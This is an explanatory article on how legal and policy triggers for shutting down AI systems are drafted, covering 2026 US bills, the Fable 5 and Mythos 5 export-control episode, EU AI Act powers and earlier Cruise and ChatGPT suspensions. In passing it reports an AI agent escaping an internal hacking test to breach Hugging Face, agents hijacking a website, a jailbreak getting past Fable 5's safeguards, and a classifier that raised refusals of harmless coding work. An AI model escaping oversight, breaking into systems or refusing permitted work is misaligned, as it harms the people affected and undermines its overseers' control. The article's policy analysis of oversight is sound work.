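# Conditions that require an AI system to be shut down: how they are drafted and what they leave unclear

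## What a shutdown trigger is and how the current lists arose

A shutdown trigger is an event or finding that, under a law, an official order or a company policy, requires or permits someone to halt an AI system. Shutdown means stopping the system for everyone. Slowing it, removing a capability or cutting off some users is a lesser measure. Triggers appear in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, in US bills, in regulators' orders, and in the policies of developers (organisations that train AI models) and operators (organisations that run or use AI systems).

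Lists of triggers tend to be short. A typical one might read:

> The operator must halt the system if a regulator orders it, harm is documented, the system makes an unauthorised decision, or its behaviour cannot be explained.

This list is illustrative and comes from no particular statute, though each item resembles something in a real text. Two people can read it correctly and still disagree about whether its conditions have been met. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises a customer a refund that the airline's policy does not allow. One manager sees an unauthorised decision and a documented loss. Another points out that the airline put the chatbot there to handle refunds, that the sum was forty dollars, and that everyone can explain the promise as a mistake about the policy. The passive verbs add to the ambiguity. Harm "is documented" and behaviour "cannot be explained", but the list does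 not specify who must document the harm or explain the behaviour.

### The six parts of a trigger clause

A complete trigger clause settles which systems it covers, what event sets it off, what evidence of the event is enough, who decides, what that person must then do, and when the halt ends. Take an invented example from a hospital that uses an AI system to suggest insulin doses:

> If the ward log shows that the insulin assistant has proposed a dose above the prescriber's ceiling twice within 24 hours, the chief pharmacist must switch the assistant off on every ward within one hour. It stays off until the chief pharmacist has signed a written account of the cause.

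| Part | Words in the example | What people would dispute without them |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "the insulin assistant" | Whether the clause reaches a second dosing tool from the same supplier |
| Event | a proposal above the ceiling, "twice within 24 hours" | Whether one bad proposal is enough, or whether a nurse must have given the dose |
| Evidence | "the ward log shows" | Whether a nurse's recollection counts |
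| Who decides | "the chief pharmacist" | Whether the supplier can overrule the hospital |
| What must be done | "switch the assistant off on every ward within one hour" | Whether an on-screen warning would do |
| When it ends | "a written account of the cause" | Whether the assistant comes back next morning because nobody objected |

If the pharmacist never finds the cause, the assistant stays shut down, which the hospital may not want. But two people who read the clause will at least agree on whether it applies.

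The four-item list, by comparison, consists almost entirely of events. It describes the action in one word, "halt", and gives no condition for ending it. The first item is also odd because a regulator's order is someone else's decision to halt the system, and the list omits what triggered that decision.

Real bills do better, though unevenly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the most direct of the current US proposals, sets numerical tests for which systems it covers, defines "covered incidents", names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the decision-maker, and lists actions ranging from suspending single accounts to full shutdown. The only evidence requirement is that the Secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred. A company can ask for reconsideration or go to court, but if it does neither, nothing in the text ends the order.

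### Three duties that are easy to confuse

People who support a "kill switch" may have any of three obligations in mind: to be able to shut a system down, to shut it down when a stated condition is met, or to obey an official who orders a shutdown. A factory owner, for example, might be required to fit a press with a stop button, to have staff use the button whenever a guard comes loose, and to stop the press when a safety inspector orders it. Each obligation can exist without the others, so an owner might have to keep a working button without ever being required to use it.

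The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require companies within its scope to maintain the technical means to stop a system and to carry out an order from the Secretary. A company that becomes aware of a covered incident would have to report it within 15 days, but nothing in the bill requires the company to stop the system in the meantime. The closest provision requires the Secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider graduated measures that apply on "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. That provision concerns what a company must be technically able to do, so it is unclear whether a rule based on it could force a company to act without an order. The Secretary "may" issue an order but is not required to. A covered incident is therefore a trigger only in the sense that it permits a shutdown, without requiring anyone to begin one.

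Political support is strongest for the least contentious of these duties, being able to shut a system down. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Legislators can learn little from this result about when voters would want a system shut down.

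### Rules and standards

Whoever drafts a trigger also has to choose how much of it to settle in advance. A rule fixes the condition beforehand, such as ten deaths, while a standard, such as unreasonable risk, leaves it to judgement. Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, set out the trade-off in a 1992 article, "Rules versus Standards". He distinguishes the two by when the law's content is decided. The legislature decides what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a regulator or a judge decides what a standard requires afterwards.

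Rules therefore take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because every company must guess what the decider will think and every decider must work out the answer afresh. The extra drafting is worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, while standards do better when situations are rare and unlike one another. Kaplow also cautioned against blaming a poor fit on the use of a rule when the problem is that the rule is too simple. For example, a ten-death threshold misses an accident that kills nine people and injures four hundred, but a longer rule could count the injuries too.

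The frequency argument seems to favor standards over precise rules for frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable), because the incidents so far have been few and have had little in common. The need for speed is a reason to use precise rules instead. An engineer on call at night cannot wait to learn how a regulator would weigh the risk, so a condition that the engineer can check alone may be worth writing even if it applies only once.

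Current proposals mix rules and standards. The AI Kill Switch Act has a rule of ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but it also has a much looser category of "loss-of-control" scenarios. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act speak of models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which is a standard. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Rep. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, prefers to have Congress set broad standards and principles and let agencies carry them out, since specific requirements in a statute could need revisiting as the technology changes. In Kaplow's terms, this lets an agency turn a standard into a rule before the event rather than after it.

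Lieu's own bill does this only in part. It requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, to update the definitions of the covered companies and technology each year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that the agency would also decide which incidents count, but the clause on updating definitions does not mention incidents. The agency therefore has no express instruction to define incidents, the part of the bill that most needs more detail.

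### From principles to statutes, 2020 to 2025

The idea of switching off a misbehaving AI system entered official texts as a design principle. In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, including "governable", which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. In 2024 the OECD revised its 2019 AI principles to add that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk undue harm or show undesired behaviour. Both texts call for the ability to stop a system, but they don't specify when anyone must use it or define "unintended" or "undesired". Those words have since appeared in bills with legal force.

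California came close to turning the principle into law. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut those models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this kill switch requirement as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that it went well beyond anything negotiators had considered for the EU AI Act. The bill also placed duties on providers of computing power and on auditors, so the veto is weak evidence about how a shutdown clause would fare alone.

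Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without a kill switch. The statute, as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces it, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These provisions give no official the power to stop a model, but the statute can create a shutdown duty indirectly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they respond to critical safety incidents. The statute does not require them to include a stopping condition in the framework, but a developer that includes one must by law honour it.

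New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and a bill since approved in Illinois follow a similar pattern. In an analysis that runs to June 2026, CSIS noted that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included a kill switch, and concluded that the idea had lost support. That was a fair reading of the state bills, but the idea reappeared in Congress within weeks.

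### The incidents of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. Roll Call reported that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month. Lieu's office wrote afterwards that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law to shut down those systems", but the directive barred only foreign nationals and led to a shutdown because Anthropic could not block them alone. A duty to be able to stop a system should therefore include being able to stop part of it.

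In July, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from an internal test of its hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. More disclosures followed. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

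The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website bears a print date of 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. That timing casts doubt on news coverage that presented the bill as a response to the breach. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) linked the two, and the sponsors' own statement names both the breach and the Anthropic episode as problems that the bill addresses. However, the bill may not cover the breach. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, a covered incident must happen outside structured testing and the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas this breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

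### The proposals and where they stand

Lieu and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. The text does not make clear whether "such technology" means one model or a company's whole line of them. If it means one model, the revenue test would leave out a new model during its first months on sale, because it had earned nothing the year before. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

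The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was introduced on the same day. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, lists Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as the bill's leads. The bill grew out of their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It includes a power to suspend a model's development or deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, and no bill text had followed as of late November.

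Also on 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would set federal safety requirements for frontier models and create emergency authority to stop dangerous ones (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December the outline had become a discussion draft, but its sponsors had not yet introduced it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

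Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Requiring approval often lets the government block a dangerous model before release, which reduces the need for a shutdown trigger, though one still matters for dangers discovered after release. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would all place a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act would give its shutdown power to Homeland Security. If Congress passed both this act and one of the others, two departments could each order a halt, on different conditions.

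On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence outright. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". The phrase is popular with politicians of both parties but has no agreed legal meaning.

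In September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, California governor Newsom issued an executive order that calls on an expert panel to develop new AI safety measures. Chen (2026), in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*, presented the order as a move towards a shutdown mechanism, although someone would still have to write the conditions for using it. On 7 December, state lawmakers introduced a package that would temporarily pause work on self-improving AI and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of these requirements if Congress adopted it as written.

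None of the federal proposals is law. Any bill that has not passed when the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic Caucus that day, plans to release a separate bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. The wording of all these triggers may change within weeks.

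## Shutdown by order under powers that already exist

A regulator's order seems to be the clearest trigger for a shutdown. Deciding whether harm is serious or behaviour is unexplained takes judgement, but someone who knows nothing about AI could check whether a signed and dated order has arrived. The company also does not have to agree with the regulator's reasons.

Deciding what counts as an order is difficult. Suppose a hospital in Leeds runs a triage assistant on an American model and has promised its insurer that it will halt the assistant "if a regulator orders it". In one week, the data protection authority writes to ask whether the hospital has considered a pause, an official at the health department calls to suggest one, and the US government forbids the model's developer from serving foreigners. The insurer might count all three as orders, while the hospital's lawyer might count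 none of them.

### What counts as an order

The clause does not name an authority, and shutdown orders rarely come from AI regulators. An export control office, a motor vehicle department and a data protection authority issued the orders described below, each under a law written for another purpose. A clause limited to AI regulators would not have covered any of these orders. "Any public authority" is too broad, because it includes a town council.

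Officials can also exceed their powers. A condition that requires a company to halt on any order would make it obey unlawful ones, but limiting the condition to lawful orders leaves the company to decide whether an order is lawful. Legal systems often deal with this by requiring the recipient to comply first and contest the order afterwards. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a challenge in the EU's courts does not suspend the contested act unless the court orders it, and a US company generally needs a judge to grant a stay or an injunction. If a shutdown condition doesn't mention appeals, a reader could assume that filing a challenge is enough to keep the system running.

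Officials usually ask before they order, so it matters whether a request counts as an order. It should be treated as one if the recipient would break the law by ignoring it. The document's title is a less reliable guide, because the EU AI Act uses the word "request" for a demand that a company can be fined for refusing.

A foreign order binds the supplier but affects its customers everywhere. The Leeds hospital has no duty to obey the US government, but it loses the model anyway, probably without compensation. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for British businesses, notes that Anthropic's standard terms let the company suspend its service without liability where the law prohibits providing it.

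A shutdown clause could define a "regulatory order" as a legally binding written instruction from a public authority, citing a legal power, that tells the developer or operator to stop the system. The order would count from when it takes effect until the authority withdraws it or a court suspends it. This definition excludes telephone calls, letters that only request a shutdown, and orders addressed to anyone else. A hospital that also wants to stop the system in those cases should write them into the clause as a separate trigger.

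### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

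Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had under ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the text, the letter's central term was that Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

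Those terms did not explicitly require Anthropic to switch the models off. Anthropic did so only because it had no quick way to block just foreign users. Strictly speaking, a clause saying "halt if a regulator orders a halt" would not have applied to the best-known shutdown of an AI model so far. To cover such cases, the clause would also need to include orders that a company can obey only by halting.

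#### The stated ground

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control arm, tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions he cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

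Reporters who saw the letter described it differently. Reuters wrote that officials feared use by foreign military intelligence. Bloomberg wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions can be right, because a letter can name a legal test without giving the facts that satisfy it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would enable, and that he applied a provision about certain countries to all foreign nationals. He also did not mention cybersecurity, as Gizmodo reported, although both sides focused on it everywhere else.

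#### Each side's account

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case, which comes mainly from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In this account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Sacks said this made a cyber weapon operable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, it used export controls as a last resort.

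An unnamed official gave a similar account of events in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), but added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This condition is different from fixing the jailbreak, because Anthropic could have repaired its safeguards and still had to wait for federal agencies to secure their networks.

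In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to halt a model over a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no company can yet make a model that resists every such technique.

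By 30 June Anthropic had more evidence. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the Amazon report could check it. The government has published nothing comparable. When a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in July, he denied that a telephone call had prompted the letter and said it rested on a risk evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not describe the evaluation, and said that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does the assessment work.

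If Sacks is right about the earlier request, a policy of halting on an official request would have taken Fable 5 offline before any order was issued and without legal process. Anthropic's published statements do not describe a refused request, and the company wrote that nobody had disclosed to it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Because accounts of a request can conflict, a policy that treats requests as grounds for shutdown should at least require them to be in writing.

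#### The terms of return

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, this time to exempt Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and said appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

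On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He explained the decision publicly by saying that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW, he also wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's list of commitments includes early government access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

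Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also led to more refusals of harmless coding work. It is unclear which of these steps was enough, or whether all were needed. The classifier dealt with the jailbreak, and the commitments concerned future conduct. Neither was specific to foreign military intelligence, the risk Lutnick had formally relied on.

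#### The missing standard

In a letter dated 18 June, while the models were still down, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had required, whether it had judged other models by the same measure, what criteria would end the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Two of them, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, each introduced a bill five weeks later that included a power to stop AI models.

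No published standard answers those questions. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* describes the outcome as a settlement negotiated in private letters, which left outsiders unable to tell what had triggered the action or what had satisfied the government. Kessler's testimony confirmed that there was little procedure. Unlike licence decisions, an "is informed" letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and this one had no interagency review. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), but according to its own summary, that rule concerns chips and data centres and does not set criteria for halting a model.

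Without a standard, it is also impossible to rule out favouritism. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Officials may have had good technical reasons for treating the models differently, and a published test would have let other people check them.

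The courts did not settle whether the order was lawful. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, but it is doubtful that someone who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the reply has received the technology behind it. Mayer Brown points out that BIS issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already apply. Rozenshtein, however, thought the legal framework at least plausible, especially for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls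 in Law360* (2026).

Anthropic had to decide in an evening, and months later specialists still could not say whether the order was lawful. This is the strongest argument against making the duty in a shutdown clause depend on an order's lawfulness.

### Correction, withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets out its powers in advance, which makes them easier to examine than the US letter. Article 79 gives national authorities powers over AI systems, and Article 93 gives the European Commission powers over the general-purpose models underlying them. Both articles distinguish withdrawal from recall. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing it from being made available on the market, and recall as getting it returned, taken out of service or disabled. Only recall is a shutdown in the ordinary sense, because a withdrawn system could keep running for customers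 who already have it.

#### Article 79

Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority, which polices product safety in a member state, must first have "sufficient reason" to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act uses product law's concept of risk, under which the danger must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does not act adequately, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the system on the national market under Article 79(5). It must notify the Commission and the other member states, which can object.

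Authorities can therefore open an investigation because a system poses a risk, but they can issue the order only if the system is non-compliant. If a dangerous system complies with every rule, Article 82 applies instead, but only if the system is high-risk, the Act's category for uses such as recruitment and medical devices.

Because this power depends on non-compliance, changes to the Act's timetable affect when authorities can use it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the high-risk duties. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The procedure in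 Article 79 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, so authorities can already use it, but only against breaches of duties that are in force. They can act on a banned practice, such as social scoring, but if a hiring tool fails the Act's accuracy requirement, they will have to use a different law or wait until that requirement applies.

#### Article 93

The European Commission can ask for an AI model to be withdrawn under a looser condition than summaries usually suggest. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, in the Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, allows it to request measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider, the Act's term for a company that places a model on the market, to comply with certain documentation and representation duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Only a request for measures to reduce a risk also requires that a formal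 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the EU.

The evidence requirement applies to the middle item, mitigation, which is milder than recall. On the face of the text, the Commission could request a recall without the evaluation it needs before requesting mitigation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes recall as a power for "serious cases", which is a sensible prediction of how the Commission will behave, but Article 93 contains no such words. A company resisting a recall would probably argue that "necessary and appropriate", together with the general EU principle of proportionality, requires at least as much evidence for the harsher step, but the article does not expressly settle the point.

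The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a requested measure up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the powers are meant to escalate, from demands for documents through evaluations to requests for measures. Before requesting measures, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Fable 5 dispute also ended in commitments, but Article 93 requires a formal decision to make them binding.

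These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not delay them. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the underlying duties. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, says the Commission prefers to start with informal technical talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. A clause triggered by a "regulatory order" should therefore count an Article 93 recall request as an order, but not the technical talks that come before it.

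### Orders about permits and personal data

Other authorities have stopped AI systems without an AI statute. They applied legal tests for road permits and personal data, which shaped each order's scope and how it ended.

#### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while pulling over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect.

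The department relied on several grounds in its regulations. It can suspend a permit if it finds, based on the vehicles' performance, that they are not safe for public operation, or if the company's conduct makes testing an unreasonable risk to the public. It can also act if a manufacturer has misrepresented safety information, and it accused Cruise of not showing officials the footage of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

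The usual lists of AI shutdown triggers do not include this last ground, which is whether the regulator can believe the company. A regulator that depends on a company's own logs may reasonably want to stop a system when it cannot believe the company. The order was narrower than a shutdown, since Cruise kept its permit to test cars with a safety driver. It had no end date, and Cruise had to satisfy the department before reinstatement. Cruise went further and paused driverless operations across the country two days after the order. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators about the crash. It had not resumed carrying passengers without a driver in California when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

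#### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023 under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The article lets an authority temporarily or permanently limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante found that OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It could act on these findings without showing that ChatGPT had hurt anyone.

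This order forbade OpenAI to process the data of people in Italy. Like Lutnick's letter, it did not tell the company to switch off its product, but OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy. OpenAI could sort users by location well enough to limit the shutdown to one country, whereas Anthropic could not sort them by nationality and had to stop service worldwide.

In April the Garante also published the conditions OpenAI had to meet, including clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. Most of the first steps were due by 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. The suspension had lasted about four weeks, longer than the one in the Fable 5 case, but anyone could read the terms for ending it. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

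The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot had become popular within days. On 28 January 2025 it gave the companies behind the service 20 days to explain what data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. The order came before the 20 days were up because the companies refused to accept the regulator's authority, and it had little to do with the chatbot's behaviour.

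DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But the company had published the weights of its main models, so other companies could run copies that the order did not cover. Once a model's weights are public, an order that stops the developer's service cannot stop every copy of the model.

### The proposed UK power

British ministers would find it harder to do what Lutnick did. NEPIC explains that the Export Control Act 2002 could cover some AI technology, but the Act controls what leaves the country, so it would not directly prevent a UK company from using a UK system. One MP has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers have an AI system, or the data centre that runs it, shut down. In NEPIC's paraphrase, they would need "reasonable grounds" for believing both that the technology had been compromised and that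 it would probably endanger lives or disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale. When NEPIC's article appeared in July 2026, the bill was still before Parliament and the amendment was only a proposal.

The evidence test is the best part of the wording. "Reasonable grounds" is a familiar phrase in British law and generally means that the facts must be enough to persuade a reasonable person as well as the official. A minister who had heard only a verbal account of a jailbreak would have some trouble meeting that test. The AI Kill Switch Act uses only the word "determines" and sets no such test.

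The word "compromised" is a weakness in the amendment because in cybersecurity it normally means that an intruder has gained access or control. That fits a hacked model well, but it fits less well if a model does damage because of a flaw in its training, with no intruder involved. Since the amendment joins its conditions with "and", all of them must be met, so the government could be certain that such a model was about to black out a city and still lack the power to stop it. Replacing "has been compromised" with "is acting outside its operator's control, whatever the cause" would cover such a model, though someone would then have to define "control".

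## Duties to stop one's own system

Officials often learn of a problem from the company that runs the system, so an order to shut it down can come days or weeks late. Some laws therefore require an organisation to stop its own system without waiting for an order. These duties depend on what the organisation knows, or ought to know, and on what happens if it wrongly decides to keep the system running.

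Suppose a recruitment agency in Rotterdam uses an AI tool from a Danish supplier to rank job applicants. A manager notices that hardly anyone over fifty has reached the interview stage since March. The tool may be at fault, or few older people may have applied. No authority knows about this. Under the EU AI Act, the supplier and the agency would have different duties.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

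As a provider, the Danish supplier has a duty under *Article 20* of the Act (European Commission's consolidated text). A provider that considers, or has "reason to consider", that its high-risk system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, "as appropriate". Either belief or evidence is enough, so the supplier can't escape the duty by leaving complaints unread. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article uses "suspect", which is looser than the legal text.

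The condition is a breach of the Act rather than a danger to people. A gap in the technical documentation would meet it, and the supplier could fix that by completing the documentation. If the system is dangerous, a separate paragraph requires the supplier to investigate the causes at once and inform the authorities. That paragraph does not itself require the supplier to stop anything, and its reference to "the nature of the non-compliance" seems to imply that every dangerous system is also in breach. Even when a system is in breach, disabling it is only one of four options, and the supplier has the first choice among them.

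The agency has a stricter duty than the supplier, though it probably knows less about the tool. It is a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system. Under *Article 26*, as the European Commission publishes it, a deployer must suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions "may result" in a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the supplier or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The article does not provide for a lesser measure, such as having a person re-read every rejected application.

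The words "may result" make the condition easy to meet, but "risk" again means a danger beyond what is reasonable for the product's purpose. A few rejected fifty-year-olds would not meet the condition. If the manager compared the ages of rejected applicants with those of all applicants and found a large gap that qualifications did not explain, the agency would have trouble denying that it had reason to consider a risk.

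Other parts of Article 26(5) are less clear. The deployer must inform others "without undue delay", but the duty to suspend use is in a separate clause that gives no deadline. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, the Act's term for certain listed harms, it must report the incident immediately, but the article does not expressly require it to suspend use. It would have to do so only if the incident also gave it reason to consider that there was a risk, as most incidents would. The article also does not specify when use may resume.

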